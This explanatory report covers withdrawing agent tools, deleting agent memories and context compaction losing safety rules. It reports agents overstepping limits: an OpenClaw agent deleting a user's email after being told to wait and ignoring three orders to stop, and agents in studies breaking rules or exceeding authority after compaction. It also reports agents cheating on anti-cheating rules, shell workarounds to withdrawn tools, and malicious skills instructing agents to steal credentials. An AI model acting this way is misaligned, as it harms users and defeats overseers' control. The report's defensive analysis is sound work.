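| Code or remote service | A small server that runs the command | Still accepts calls from other programs |
| Credential | A database password with write access | Still valid |
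| Skills | A skill for correcting refunds, whose script calls the server directly | Still changes the database |
| Plans and memories | A note that says to fix wrong prices with `write_db` | Still prompts the assistant to try |

*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what can happen when only a skill's visible entry is removed. In its 88 test cases, old transcripts, memories, files or tool definitions still contained enough material to rebuild a revoked skill. Without a defence, the rebuilding succeeded in all 88 cases, and in 24 the skill also returned to a simulated registry. Because the researchers put the material there deliberately, the result shows that rebuilding is possible but not how often agents do it.

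### Finding dependants, stopping new use and revoking access

The safest order for withdrawing a tool is to find what depends on it, stop new use, revoke its credential, remove its description, repair or retire the dependent skills, and log later attempts to call it.

To find what depends on the tool, the team searches the assistant's skills, notes, instructions and scheduled jobs for the tool's name and the server's address. It also checks which other programs log in to the database with the same password. At the shop, the team finds the refund skill, a stock-count skill, the note about prices and, less expectedly, the deployment program, which uses the password to apply database changes. Every deployment would have failed if the team had revoked the password first, so it now gives the deployment program its own account.

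Later steps can destroy the evidence, as with the note about the migration check. In Song and colleagues' skill library, for example, retiring a skill also removes its links in the dependency graph.

Next, the team blocks new uses of the tool. The server refuses new jobs but lets running ones finish, and the skill library rejects any new skill that calls `write_db`. Without this step, the assistant could write another dependent skill while the team was still listing the existing ones. Revoking the password during a job could also leave a correction half done, with a refund recorded but the order total unchanged.

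Software registries also distinguish between discouraging use and removal. Python's package index lets a publisher "yank" a release, after which installers skip it unless a project requires that exact version. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now classes its features as active, deprecated or removed, and deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a skill marketplace where deprecated skills rank lower in searches, while disabled ones disappear from the results until they pass a new check. According to Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, moderators on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, can unhide a skill but cannot restore a revoked version. A long warning period suits an outdated tool, but `write_db` is dangerous, so the shop should block new use on the day it decides to withdraw it.

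Revoking the credential blocks callers that the search missed, because the database then rejects the password from any program. The team has to cancel the password in the database itself, since deleting it from the assistant's configuration would leave any copy in a script or an old transcript working.

Remote services can be harder to cut off. Many use OAuth, a standard under which a client holds a short-lived access token and often a refresh token that can obtain new ones. OAuth has a standard request for revoking either token, but if only the access token is revoked, the client may still be able to use the refresh token to get another. Some services also accept an access token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server may also give the agent an identifier for something it has opened, such as a database transaction, and that identifier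 remains valid after the connection closes. MCP therefore advises servers to check the caller's authorisation each time the agent uses such an identifier.

If the team removed the description before revoking the password, a reviewer would see no write tool in the assistant's list and might conclude that the assistant could no longer write. But the refund skill's script would keep changing the database.

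### Removing the description, repairing skills and watching for calls

An MCP server can notify clients that its tool list has changed, but a team can't rely on this notice to stop an agent from using a withdrawn tool. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server sends the notice only to clients that have asked for it, and a client on a local connection has to ask again after reconnecting. Clients may also keep a cached list, which the specification's sample response marks as fresh for five minutes. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users complained that the editor did not act on the notice during a session. Once the password no longer works, an outdated list causes only some failed calls.

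Leaving the description in place permanently would cause a different problem, because the assistant would keep planning to use the tool and then look for a way round the failure. Agent software often encourages such workarounds. The Model Context Protocol recommends passing a tool's execution errors to the model so it can correct itself and retry. When a skill fails in the system built by Song and colleagues, the planner can substitute another with the same goal. The shop's refusal message should therefore explain that the team withdrew the tool on purpose and that the assistant should ask a developer to make the change.

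The team then deals with the dependants. It rewrites the refund skill to draft the command and send it to a developer. It gives the stock-count skill a read-only account, since that skill only ever read data, and deletes the note about prices. It tests both skills after revoking the password, because before then a badly repaired skill that still called `write_db` would have passed. Neither skill works between the revocation and its repair. For a tool that is outdated but harmless, the team could make the repairs during the warning period and repeat the tests after revocation.

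Finally, the team leaves a small program at the server's old address that rejects every call and records who made it. The database also records attempts to log in with the old password. If the team deleted the server instead, a forgotten monthly job would fail without anyone learning that it existed. The placeholder also keeps the old name in use. MCP tool names need to be unique only within one server, so another server could later offer a different `write_db`, and an old skill might call it by mistake.

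Flagging an action in a log does not stop it, but test results can still count a flagged attack as defeated. Shan and colleagues report that their defence cut the number of successful rebuilds from 88 to ten. But it blocked only 13 of the benchmark's 160 cases, and flagged another 73 while letting the action continue. In a second test, with 30 attacks and ten ordinary tasks, it blocked nothing and flagged 24 cases, and the results count exactly 24 attacks as defeated. Most of the reported improvement therefore seems to come from counting flagged attacks as failed attacks. Shan and colleagues also caution that flags are not evidence of enforcement.

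### Copies that a registry cannot recall

The shop controls its own server and database, but a public registry has much less control over a skill that thousands of people have installed. A malware campaign showed this in the summer of 2026 on skills.sh, a public catalogue of agent skills run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how attackers published imitations of skills for popular AI tools under similar names. One family of these skills was harmless while it gathered its first installs, and turned malicious on 11 July. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reported that the skills then contained instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens and send them to the attackers.

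By 2 August the family had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure is not a count of victims, because one user can install a skill many times and some installs predate the malicious version.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting platforms removed the listings and code repositories within twelve hours of being told. The removal did not affect copies that users had already installed or copies on sites that had mirrored the listings. Installing a skill means copying a folder of files, which the agent then uses without checking the registry, and the skill standard gives registries no way to revoke a copy. Users had to delete the skills themselves, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* noted. They also had to assume that the attackers had their credentials, which deleting the skills would not cancel.

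Skills removed from ClawHub can likewise survive elsewhere. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in an April 2026 snapshot of the marketplace, and by mid-July only 23 were still identifiable there. That 96% drop counts only marketplace listings. In February, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* had found that deleted skills remained in the marketplace's public GitHub backup, which many people copied for their own use. ClawHub's current rules, in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, provide for hiding listings, revoking releases, banning publishers and cancelling publishing tokens, but don't cover copies that users have installed.

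Even deleting the local copy of a skill may not be enough. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes early ClawHub skills that set up scheduled jobs on the user's computer, which kept the attackers' connection open after the user removed the skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) documents a skill that, after running once, made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never called the skill again.

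A tool that runs on someone else's server is easier to withdraw. ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way of adding tools, ran entirely on their providers' servers, so users had no local copies that could keep running. Li and colleagues recount that OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut down the whole system three weeks later. A comparable recall for skills would require agents to check a list of revoked versions before loading a skill, and the standard would have to define that list.

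### Permission and ability

An agent that loses a tool may still be able to do the same job another way. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that installing a skill gives an agent no privileges that its session didn't already have, since the skill works through the agent's existing command line, files, network access and credentials. Removing the skill therefore leaves those privileges in place.

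The shop's assistant also has a shell, which lets it run almost any program on its computer. Without `write_db`, it could still start the database's command-line program and log in with another password it finds in a configuration file. It could also write and deploy a database change that deletes the customer records, because the deployment program now has its own account with write access. The assistant might do this without intending to evade the team. When a user asks a capable agent to remove a duplicate customer and one method fails, the agent normally tries another.

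The team can close the first route by removing permission to change customer data from every account the assistant can reach. It can't close the second while the assistant still deploys software, so the team requires a developer to approve every database change before deployment. It then tests the withdrawal on a copy of the systems by asking the assistant for a result, such as deleting a customer, and checking whether the data changed by any route. A test that only calls `write_db` and gets an error would miss both routes.

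Experiments by Shan and colleagues suggest that blocking everything that resembles a withdrawn tool can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. They gave the agent 128 harmless tasks that resembled rebuilding a revoked skill, such as summarising an archive or creating a helper script. It passed 84% of them with no defence but only 19% with the most aggressive one. Another defence, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal, stopped all 88 attacks, but with it the agent failed all 64 ordinary tasks in the main benchmark.

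Removing an assistant's permission to write to the database is useful even if the assistant can still do it. An assistant that follows its instructions will stop writing to the database, and any later write through the shell is clearly a violation that the team can investigate. But to protect against an agent that ignores instructions, or an attacker who controls the agent, the team must also limit the accounts and the shell.

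### Tools that carry a check

Withdrawing a tool can also make an agent less safe. Suppose `write_db` enforces the shop's rule that a developer must approve any deletion of customer records, but the database's command-line program does not. If the team withdraws `write_db` but leaves the assistant with a working database password, the assistant can use the command-line program to delete those records without approval. When the team checks what depends on a tool, it should therefore also check what the tool prevents.

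Some agents keep many of their safety checks as tools. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes small programs to detect dangerous actions, stores them, and merges new ones with old ones. On average, more than half of the tasks in the paper's tests relied on such programs. A merged program may guard against several dangers while its name suggests only one, so a reviewer could easily underestimate the risk of removing it.

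These checks can also be faulty. With two of the models, a language-model judge found security weaknesses in more than 20% of the newly written checks on average. Withdrawing all of them would have removed the protection along with the weaknesses. Yang and colleagues instead had another agent audit and repair the checks. In programming tasks with one model, the share the judge considered risky then fell from 45% to 8%.

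The team needs to withdraw a tool that carries a check in a different order, getting the replacement check working before it stops using the tool. At the shop, the team would first move the approval step into the database, so that it applied to every account and route. It would then try a deletion through the shell on a copy of the database. If the request waited for a developer's approval, the team would begin to withdraw `write_db`.

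## Deleting a memory and everything derived from it

When the shop's team cancels a database password, every copy of it stops working at once. Deleting a memory has no such effect on its copies, and an agent makes many. The faulty note began as a developer's remark in the third week, telling the assistant to skip the migration check. By the time the team deletes the note, the same advice may sit in six other places:

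| Place | What it holds | After the team deletes the note |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The developer's original message | Unchanged |
| Summary | "Deployments go through once the migration check is off" | Unchanged, and new sessions read it |
| Search index | Numbers computed from the note's text, which let the assistant find it by meaning | Often still in the index file, with a deletion mark |
| User profile | "This developer prefers speed to extra checks" | Unchanged |
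| Pending plan | Friday's deployment, with the skip option already chosen | Runs as planned |
| Cached computation | Intermediate results from an open session in which the model read the note | Still affects the rest of that session |

Storage software can also keep copies of deleted text. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, point out that the text stays in the free pages of a database file and in backups. They also read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, and found that its delete operation writes the old text into a history table.

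The cache, the least familiar of the six, stores results for each word that depend on everything the model read before that word, so all the results after the note depend on the note. When Yao and colleagues cut only the unwanted passage out of the cache, the agent still revealed the information in up to 93% of sessions. The cut also damaged the surrounding text, so the agent's actions differed more from those of an agent that had never seen the passage than they would have if nothing had been deleted.

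### Why exact removal means replaying

Yao and colleagues' proof treats a session as a chain of steps. At step $t$ the agent combines its previous state with a new observation $o_t$, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call:

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The state $R_t$ includes the cache, the working memory and any unfinished plans. The unwanted item enters at step $\tau$, and the session is now at step $T$. The counterfactual twin receives the same observations, except that its observation at step $\tau$ omits the item.

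Both agents start in the same state and receive the same observations before step $\tau$, so their states are identical up to step $\tau - 1$ and the team can reuse them.

From step $\tau$ onwards, each state depends on the one before, so any of them may carry the item's influence, though many probably don't. To certify that a state is free of that influence, the team would have to show which parts of the previous state the model used, and the proof assumes that nobody can show this.

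The last stored state that the two agents are sure to share is therefore the one at step $\tau - 1$. Each run of $F$ moves the twin forward by one step, so reaching its state at step $T$ takes

$$T - (\tau - 1) = T - \tau + 1$$

steps. Suppose a session has 40 steps and the agent read a malicious web page at step 31. The team restores the state after step 30, removes the page's content and replays steps 31 to 40. That is ten steps, compared with forty for starting again. If the agent had read the page at step 5, the replay would take 36. This is a worst case, since an item that changed nothing would need no replay. It also counts steps and not computing time, because the model can reread recorded text much faster than it can write new text.

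The proof needs three assumptions:

- The model makes the same choices when it sees the same input, or the team can repeat the random numbers it used.
- Apart from the missing item, every later observation would have been the same.
- The agent has taken no outside action since step $\tau$ that the team cannot reverse by restoring a saved copy of the environment.

The shop fails the last two. Replaying the assistant's work would not repair the damaged orders, and no log contains the messages developers would have written if the assistant had run the check. The replay would also cover ten of the twelve weeks, because the remark came early. The method works much better for a session from this morning than for a three-month-old habit, and it doesn't cover changes to the model's weights.

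### What deletion left behind in tests

To compare ways to make an agent forget a fact, Yao and colleagues scripted 280 sessions in which the agent got the fact from its memory or a tool. The agent then used the fact in an answer and, in some sessions, in a summary or a plan. After each attempt at forgetting, they gave the agent a task where the fact would help. In 90 sessions they also asked six questions designed to draw the fact out. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model.

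| Method | Revealed the fact during the task | Revealed it to at least one of six questions |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 86–100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% |
| Remove the source but keep what the agent derived from it | 39–94% | 73–97% |
| Restore and replay | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the record had no effect in any of the three sets of tasks. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work much better until the questions varied. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget recovered the fact in 87–100% of sessions.

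In a second test, the researchers looked for influence that the agent never stated. Users had told the agent to avoid a certain provider and then withdrawn that preference. The agent then chose between this provider and a nearly equivalent one in 30 sessions, with the options in both orders. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the memory record, the agent avoided the provider every time. After they removed the source text but kept the agent's own summary, it avoided the provider 80% of the time. It never mentioned the preference, so a search of its replies would not have revealed the influence. Replay brought the avoidance rate back to 32%.

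Removing forbidden words from the whole transcript also left the agent avoiding the provider every time. This improved to 35% only when the researchers added the provider's name to the list, which required knowing in advance what the agent had inferred.

Replay saved far less when compared with a restart that used ordinary caching. It recomputed 133 tokens on average, against 202 for the cached restart and 1,235 for a full restart. The remaining advantage depended on knowing which later turns were unrelated to the fact, and it disappeared when all of them were related.

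Deleting the source together with everything derived from it also stopped the leaks. The agent's later actions still differed from the twin's, because the twin would have written its own summary and plan. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had recorded the wrong label for a button on a web page, an error that had spread to three memories. Deleting all three left the agent without the information it needed, and it named another wrong button. It got the answer right only after the system replayed the affected steps and wrote new memories.

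Two other studies tested memory that lasts between sessions. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in 50 chat histories and compared five ways of deleting them. When they deleted only the raw message, an attacker could still recover about 20% of the codes from the agent's summaries, the same rate as with no deletion. The rate was this low only because the summaries had already left out most of the codes. Rewriting the summary, deleting it or blanking out the code each reduced recovery to zero, though zero in 50 histories is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

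*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents in every test. One received a secret and then had the source record deleted, while the other never received the secret. A single direct question recovered the secret from the first agent in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secret. The second agent never produced it. These rates are weak evidence of how often real summaries keep a secret, because the "summary" in these tests was the original records joined together.

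In their second, more informative experiment, they stored the three parts of a code in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them, so that the full code appeared nowhere. Three models rebuilt it exactly in 62–99% of cases. When the researchers followed the recorded lineage and removed everything derived from the source, recovery fell to zero. But the benchmark's lineage record is complete by design, and few working agents have one.

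Saleh and colleagues also found that a scoring program can miss a leak. In one setup, the program recorded no disclosures by a Mistral model, although the secret was in 77 of the 104 replies. The instructions specified one field for the answer, and the program read another.

### Working out a deleted fact from other evidence

Lineage records cannot help with evidence that was not derived from the deleted item. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) places 456 secrets in 15 fictional conversations of about 2,900 turns each. Someone states each secret outright, and about eight ordinary messages imply it.

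In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Other messages establish four links: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns it, she is married to a certain man, and he is the finance chief. Two messages support each link, so the assistant can infer the secret from any of $2^4 = 16$ combinations of four messages. Deleting both messages for any one link breaks all 16 combinations. Deleting one message for every link removes four messages instead of two and still leaves one combination intact.

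In general, a set of deletions $X$ forgets the fact only if it includes the explicit disclosure $D$ and at least one message from every combination $S$ that implies the fact:

$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S$$

The researchers tested whether the assistant could still answer a question about the secret using its own search, and whether the same model could answer when given all the surviving evidence. In a store that retrieves single messages, deleting the disclosure cut the success rate with the assistant's own search from 91–95% to 57–60%. When given all the surviving evidence, the models still succeeded 85–99% of the time across five memory designs and four models. An assistant that can no longer answer using its own search may therefore still hold everything needed to work out the answer.

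Next, a model chose ten more messages to delete from 20 that the assistant's search had returned. The secret remained recoverable in 39–76% of cases, although three well-chosen deletions would have been enough on average to prevent recovery. In the case of the finance chief's wife, the 20 results included two useful messages, but they supported different links, so deleting both broke neither link. In a smaller set of tests, deleting all 20 reduced recovery by at most another 6.5 percentage points. The main obstacle was the search, which looked for wording similar to the request and missed messages that shared only a name with it.

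The researchers wrote these trails on purpose, so the results don't show how common such trails are. The reader model also had an easier task than a real attacker, who would have to find the evidence among thousands of messages.

*MemCut* also sets a stricter standard than matching the twin. An agent that never heard the secret would still have the ordinary messages and could reach the same conclusion from them, so a deletion can match the twin perfectly and still fail *MemCut*'s test. Yao and colleagues exclude such related evidence from their guarantee. For an unsafe habit, the stricter standard is closer to what a team wants. If the shop removed every trace of the developer's remark, the old logs would still record that deployments had failed with the check and succeeded without it, and the assistant could invent the shortcut again.

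### Asking the agent to forget

Many users can't edit an agent's memory store and can only ask the agent to forget. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BEMULA, a benchmark with 135 such requests in 50 long conversations. A request may cover a single fact, a combination of facts, a whole category, a period of time, something the agent could infer, or an old value that the user wants to replace. Each conversation has a control version without the requests, so a system earns no credit for forgetting what it never stored.

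The researchers tested six memory systems, as well as models that reread the whole conversation. No system fulfilled more than 1.5% of the requests, or two out of 135. The standard is demanding because the agent has to withstand tricks such as role play and guessing games, learn a similar new fact in most cases, and still remember three facts that nobody asked it to forget. Scores ranged from 7% to 54% on a narrower test of whether the agent treated the information as gone when asked directly.

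Most deletion requests left existing memories unchanged. A basic retrieval system saved the request as one more message. Another system compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, did delete memories, but it also removed some facts that no request covered, including a street address. A DeepSeek model that reread the whole conversation lost nothing, but in 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it answered that it did not have the information.

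An agent's reply that it has forgotten something is not evidence that it has. The shop's team should delete items through the memory store's own controls, then read the store to check that they are gone.

### Cascading deletion and its price

Cascading deletion removes an item and everything derived from it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) includes this in its definition of deletion for conversations, and notes that the deletion controls of language-model services don't remove derived messages. The idea can extend to skills. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Zep Agent Skills withdraws a skill from search when someone deletes a record the skill relied on.

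Software normally has to find each derived item before deleting it. LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues, avoids this search by encrypting each memory with a key computed from the keys of the memories it came from. Once the system destroys a memory's key, nobody can compute the keys of the memories derived from it, so those memories become unreadable everywhere, including in old backups.

To test LinEra, researchers had a language model write memories of ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets, then deleted the source messages. An attacker with every file and all the current keys recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion. When each item had its own independent key, the attacker still recovered 67, all through copies the model had written into other memories. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none.

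The guarantee requires LinEra to treat everything the model could see while writing a memory as one of its sources. If a summary draws on $f$ messages and the team deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the chance of losing the summary is

$$1 - (1-p)^f$$

With $p = 1\%$, this is about 4% for a memory based on four messages and 63% for one based on 100. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time.

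Counting only the three most similar items as a memory's sources would mean deleting fewer memories, but with whole-session summaries it let an attacker learn the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets. It is better to have the model rewrite the deleted memories from the messages that remain. After a 1% deletion, the agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting brought it back to 27.9.

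That score measures recall of ordinary facts, so a team would have to check safety separately. A cascade can also delete a lesson such as "ask before touching customer data" if the assistant learned it in the same session as the bad advice, and a rewritten summary may leave the lesson out.

### From private facts to bad habits

Most of these experiments delete a private fact with a known answer and count a failure when the agent reveals it. The shop wants its assistant to drop a habit, which is harder to search for because a habit has no exact wording and the assistant can follow it without describing it. The test with the withdrawn preference is closest to this situation. Every method in that test, including doing nothing, would have passed a search for the forbidden words.

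The paired design carries over better than the scoring. The shop could give the developer's remark to one test copy of the assistant, let it work for a while, delete the note, and compare its deployments with those of a copy that never received the remark. If the difference were as large as in the preference test, 80% against 32%, about 16 runs of each copy would usually be enough to detect it. But the team has to know which remark to test. Zhao and colleagues found that a habit can come from a mixture of harmless successes, in which case there is no single step $\tau$ to return to.

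Privacy tests are too strict in another respect. An assistant that remembers being told to skip the check, but knows that the advice is out of date, is not misbehaving. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes an agent that kept a withdrawn preference, labelled as no longer applicable. Because the record named the preference, the agent recognised three paraphrases of it and acted on none of them. An agent that had deleted the record could not have done so. This is only one example, and a label works only if the agent follows it. Labelling suits mistaken advice better than an attacker's instruction, which the agent should not read again.

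*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could remove harmful instructions planted in their memories during ordinary tasks. Each agent was given a neutral clean-up request that did not name the instruction. On average across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, the agents removed or neutralised the instruction in 86.3% of cases, but only 56.1% of all cases were clean repairs, in which they also kept every harmless memory they were supposed to keep. The agent software made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 as the model and A-MEM as the memory system, the rate of clean repairs was 93% in one agent program and 24% in another.

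These figures describe what the memory contained after the repair. The researchers did not test whether the agents then behaved well, so an instruction that had already reached a plan or a skill would not have counted as a failure.

Some instructions also share an entry with useful information. In tests of *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, no automatic method could remove such an instruction without destroying the useful fact. The system sets these entries aside for a person to review. The shop's note might need the same review if it also recorded the correct address of the live server.

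### Erasing records or keeping evidence

Investigators often need the records that a thorough deletion destroys. Replay, the most complete method of removal, is the clearest example because it requires a saved state from before the item arrived and a log of everything the agent observed afterwards. A team that erases its logs to protect privacy can no longer use it.

A record of a deletion can be useful without the deleted text. Lin and colleagues note that dependency records need not contain the content of deleted sources. The shop could record that a note existed, when the assistant wrote it, who prompted it, which skills came later and who deleted it. LinEra leaves similar information readable after a deletion. Its designers list this as a leak, since an attacker can see that an item existed and how many others came from it. But an investigator could use the same links to find what needs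 repair.

Such a record would not show what the note advised, so the team could not search for the same advice worded differently or work out why a reasonable note later caused damage. If the item is only mistaken advice, the team can keep its full text in an archive that the assistant cannot read. But if it contains personal data, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may require the team to erase it, unless an exception such as a legal claim applies. One compromise is to encrypt the evidence during an investigation and destroy the key on a fixed date.

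Saleh and colleagues tested a smaller compromise, a system that keeps a fingerprint of the deleted value, computed with a secret key, and rejects any new memory that matches it. If the fingerprint didn't depend on a key, an attacker could recover a deleted door code by computing the fingerprint of every possible code until one matched. The filter kept the deleted value from returning to memory but didn't remove copies already there. A single changed capital letter would get past it, so it can't block a habit that the assistant can describe in many ways.

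Backups need a record of deletions too. If the team restores last month's copy of the memory, everything deleted since then comes back. Lin and colleagues therefore require that later deletions and withdrawn permissions still apply to a restored memory. The shop could do this by storing the identifiers of deleted items outside the backup and removing those items again before the assistant restarts.

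The order of the steps matters as much as the choice of records. The team should first retire the note and cancel Friday's deployment, then repair the summary, the profile entry and the skills, and only then erase what it must. Chen and colleagues add in their survey of self-evolving agents that tests of a deletion should check whether the team disclosed any derived items it could not resolve. In the shop's case, those items would include the assistant's model, which the supplier has been retraining every month on sessions where the check was skipped.

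## Automatic summarising and clean-up that delete safety rules

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked her personal agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. The agent began deleting her email anyway. She ordered it to stop three times, but it carried on, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog, with a screenshot of the exchange.

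According to Yue, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older parts of a conversation with a short summary. She wrote that the summary left out her instruction. Her account fits the screenshot, where the agent still refers to a cut-off date and a list of emails to keep, though the screenshot doesn't show the summary. The missing instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages.

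If Yue is right, nobody decided to remove the safety rule. The software deleted it while making room for more work.

### How compaction loses a rule

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task eventually fills that space. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most agent software then makes room:

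1. The software tracks how many tokens the conversation takes up.
2. At a threshold, typically 90–95% of the limit, it asks a model to summarise the work so far. This is usually the model that is doing the task.
3. It starts a new context with the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the new context fills up, the model summarises again, this time from the first summary instead of the original conversation.

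A rule missing from the first summary can't reach the second unless someone repeats it or the agent reads it again in a file.

Suppose the shop's team asks the assistant to remove duplicate customer records, but to show a developer the list before deleting anything. Three hours later, the summary might record that the assistant has found 212 duplicates and saved the list, and that the next step is to delete them. The summary is accurate, and the assistant can continue working from it, but it omits the instruction to show a developer the list first.

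Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. The agent can continue without a rule, though not correctly. If the summary omits progress, the agent can recover it by rereading the files it has written, but an instruction given in conversation may exist nowhere else. A rule that hasn't yet applied also looks disposable in a summary, as it does in a usage log.

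The summary prompt in these experiments explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the summaries still left rules out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three anti-cheating rules, and the first summary omitted about one of the three on average. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. By the tenth compaction the average had risen to about two, though part of this rise is probably because GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and so accounted for more of the later summaries. Agents in this benchmark began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain the cheating.

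### From a lost rule to a violation

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created Yue's task with gpt-oss-120b and a summary prompt chosen to match the incident. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with two of the 25 where the summary kept it. These results make Yue's explanation plausible but do not confirm it.

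Chen (2026) tested the same failure more widely in *Governance Decay*, with seven models, nine rules and 1,323 runs. Five of the rules were company rules that a model would have no reason to follow unless told, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a spending limit of $100. The other four prohibited actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. In each run, the agent received a rule, then routine work, then a request that would break the rule. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke it.

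No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30% on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule had a violation rate of 47%. Violations of the company rules rose by 50 percentage points, and violations of the other four rules rose by 6. A safety test that covers only obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the increase.

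For five of the models, another model judged whether each summary had preserved the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary preserved it and in 38% of the 315 runs where it didn't. These figures include runs where outside content, such as a document the agent read, induced the loss. A smaller test with GLM-5.1 gives better evidence that losing the rule caused the violations. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

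Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company rules and 15 runs for each combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | Violations when DeepSeek acts | When GLM acts | When Claude acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |

Both models affect the failure, but the summarising model matters more. In Chen's table, changing the summarising model moves the average between 9% and 60%, while changing the acting model moves it between 29% and 55%. Chen concludes that only the summarising model drives the failure, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. Most of the summarising model's effect comes from GLM's unusually safe summaries. A team that switches to a cheaper model for summaries should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the acting model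 stays the same.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of shortening a conversation from the effect of losing the rules in it. They gave five models simulated jobs such as reversing a faulty software release, which required the release owner's approval. The agents never overstepped their authority when they had the full conversation or a summary that kept the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, they overstepped it in 87 of 100 runs, although a permitted way to finish the job was always available.

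The researchers left the rules out on purpose, so the 87% measures what can happen after rules are lost, not how often summaries lose them. They also put the agents under time pressure and used the four of ten jobs that had produced the most violations. Across all ten jobs, the rate was 62%. In a separate experiment with six other jobs, agents without the rules did no harm when the software offered no forbidden action. When it did offer one, agents that still had the rules took it in 9% of runs, so keeping a rule in context doesn't guarantee an agent will follow it.

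### Why estimates of the loss differ

Estimates of the share of rules that survive a single summary range from 17% to 81%. Wang and colleagues found the lowest share in their main test, and Salle and colleagues found the highest in 44 real coding sessions. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports a figure between the two, from a test that repeatedly compacted 20 sets of agent instructions from public code repositories.

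| What the model summarised | Rules kept after one summary |
|---|---|
| About 100,000 tokens of conversation, with one added rule (Wang and colleagues) | 17% |
| Agent instructions, with a target of half the length (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 53% |
| Programming tasks with three anti-cheating rules (Salle and colleagues) | About 69% |
| Real coding sessions with 269 user constraints (Salle and colleagues) | 81% |

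One reason for the gap is where the rule appears and whether it relates to the conversation. Wang and colleagues usually put one of 15 ready-made rules at the start, whatever the conversation was about. In the real sessions, the constraints concerned the work in progress, and users could state them late or repeat them, both of which Wang and colleagues found help rules survive summarising. Length also matters. In one set of conversations, the better summarising models kept about 90% of rules when the conversations were only 10,000 tokens long.

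The 17% average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary, one of which keeps only the last five turns. Both preserved almost no rules. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested, kept between 7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the type of conversation.

The third reason is that the constraints include descriptions of what to build. These made up more than a third of the 269 constraints in the real sessions, and summaries lost only 6% of them. Summaries lost about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of limits such as "don't touch this file". Excluding the descriptions of what to build lowers the survival rate from 81% to about 74%. A second judge model also gave a lower overall survival rate, 75.5%.

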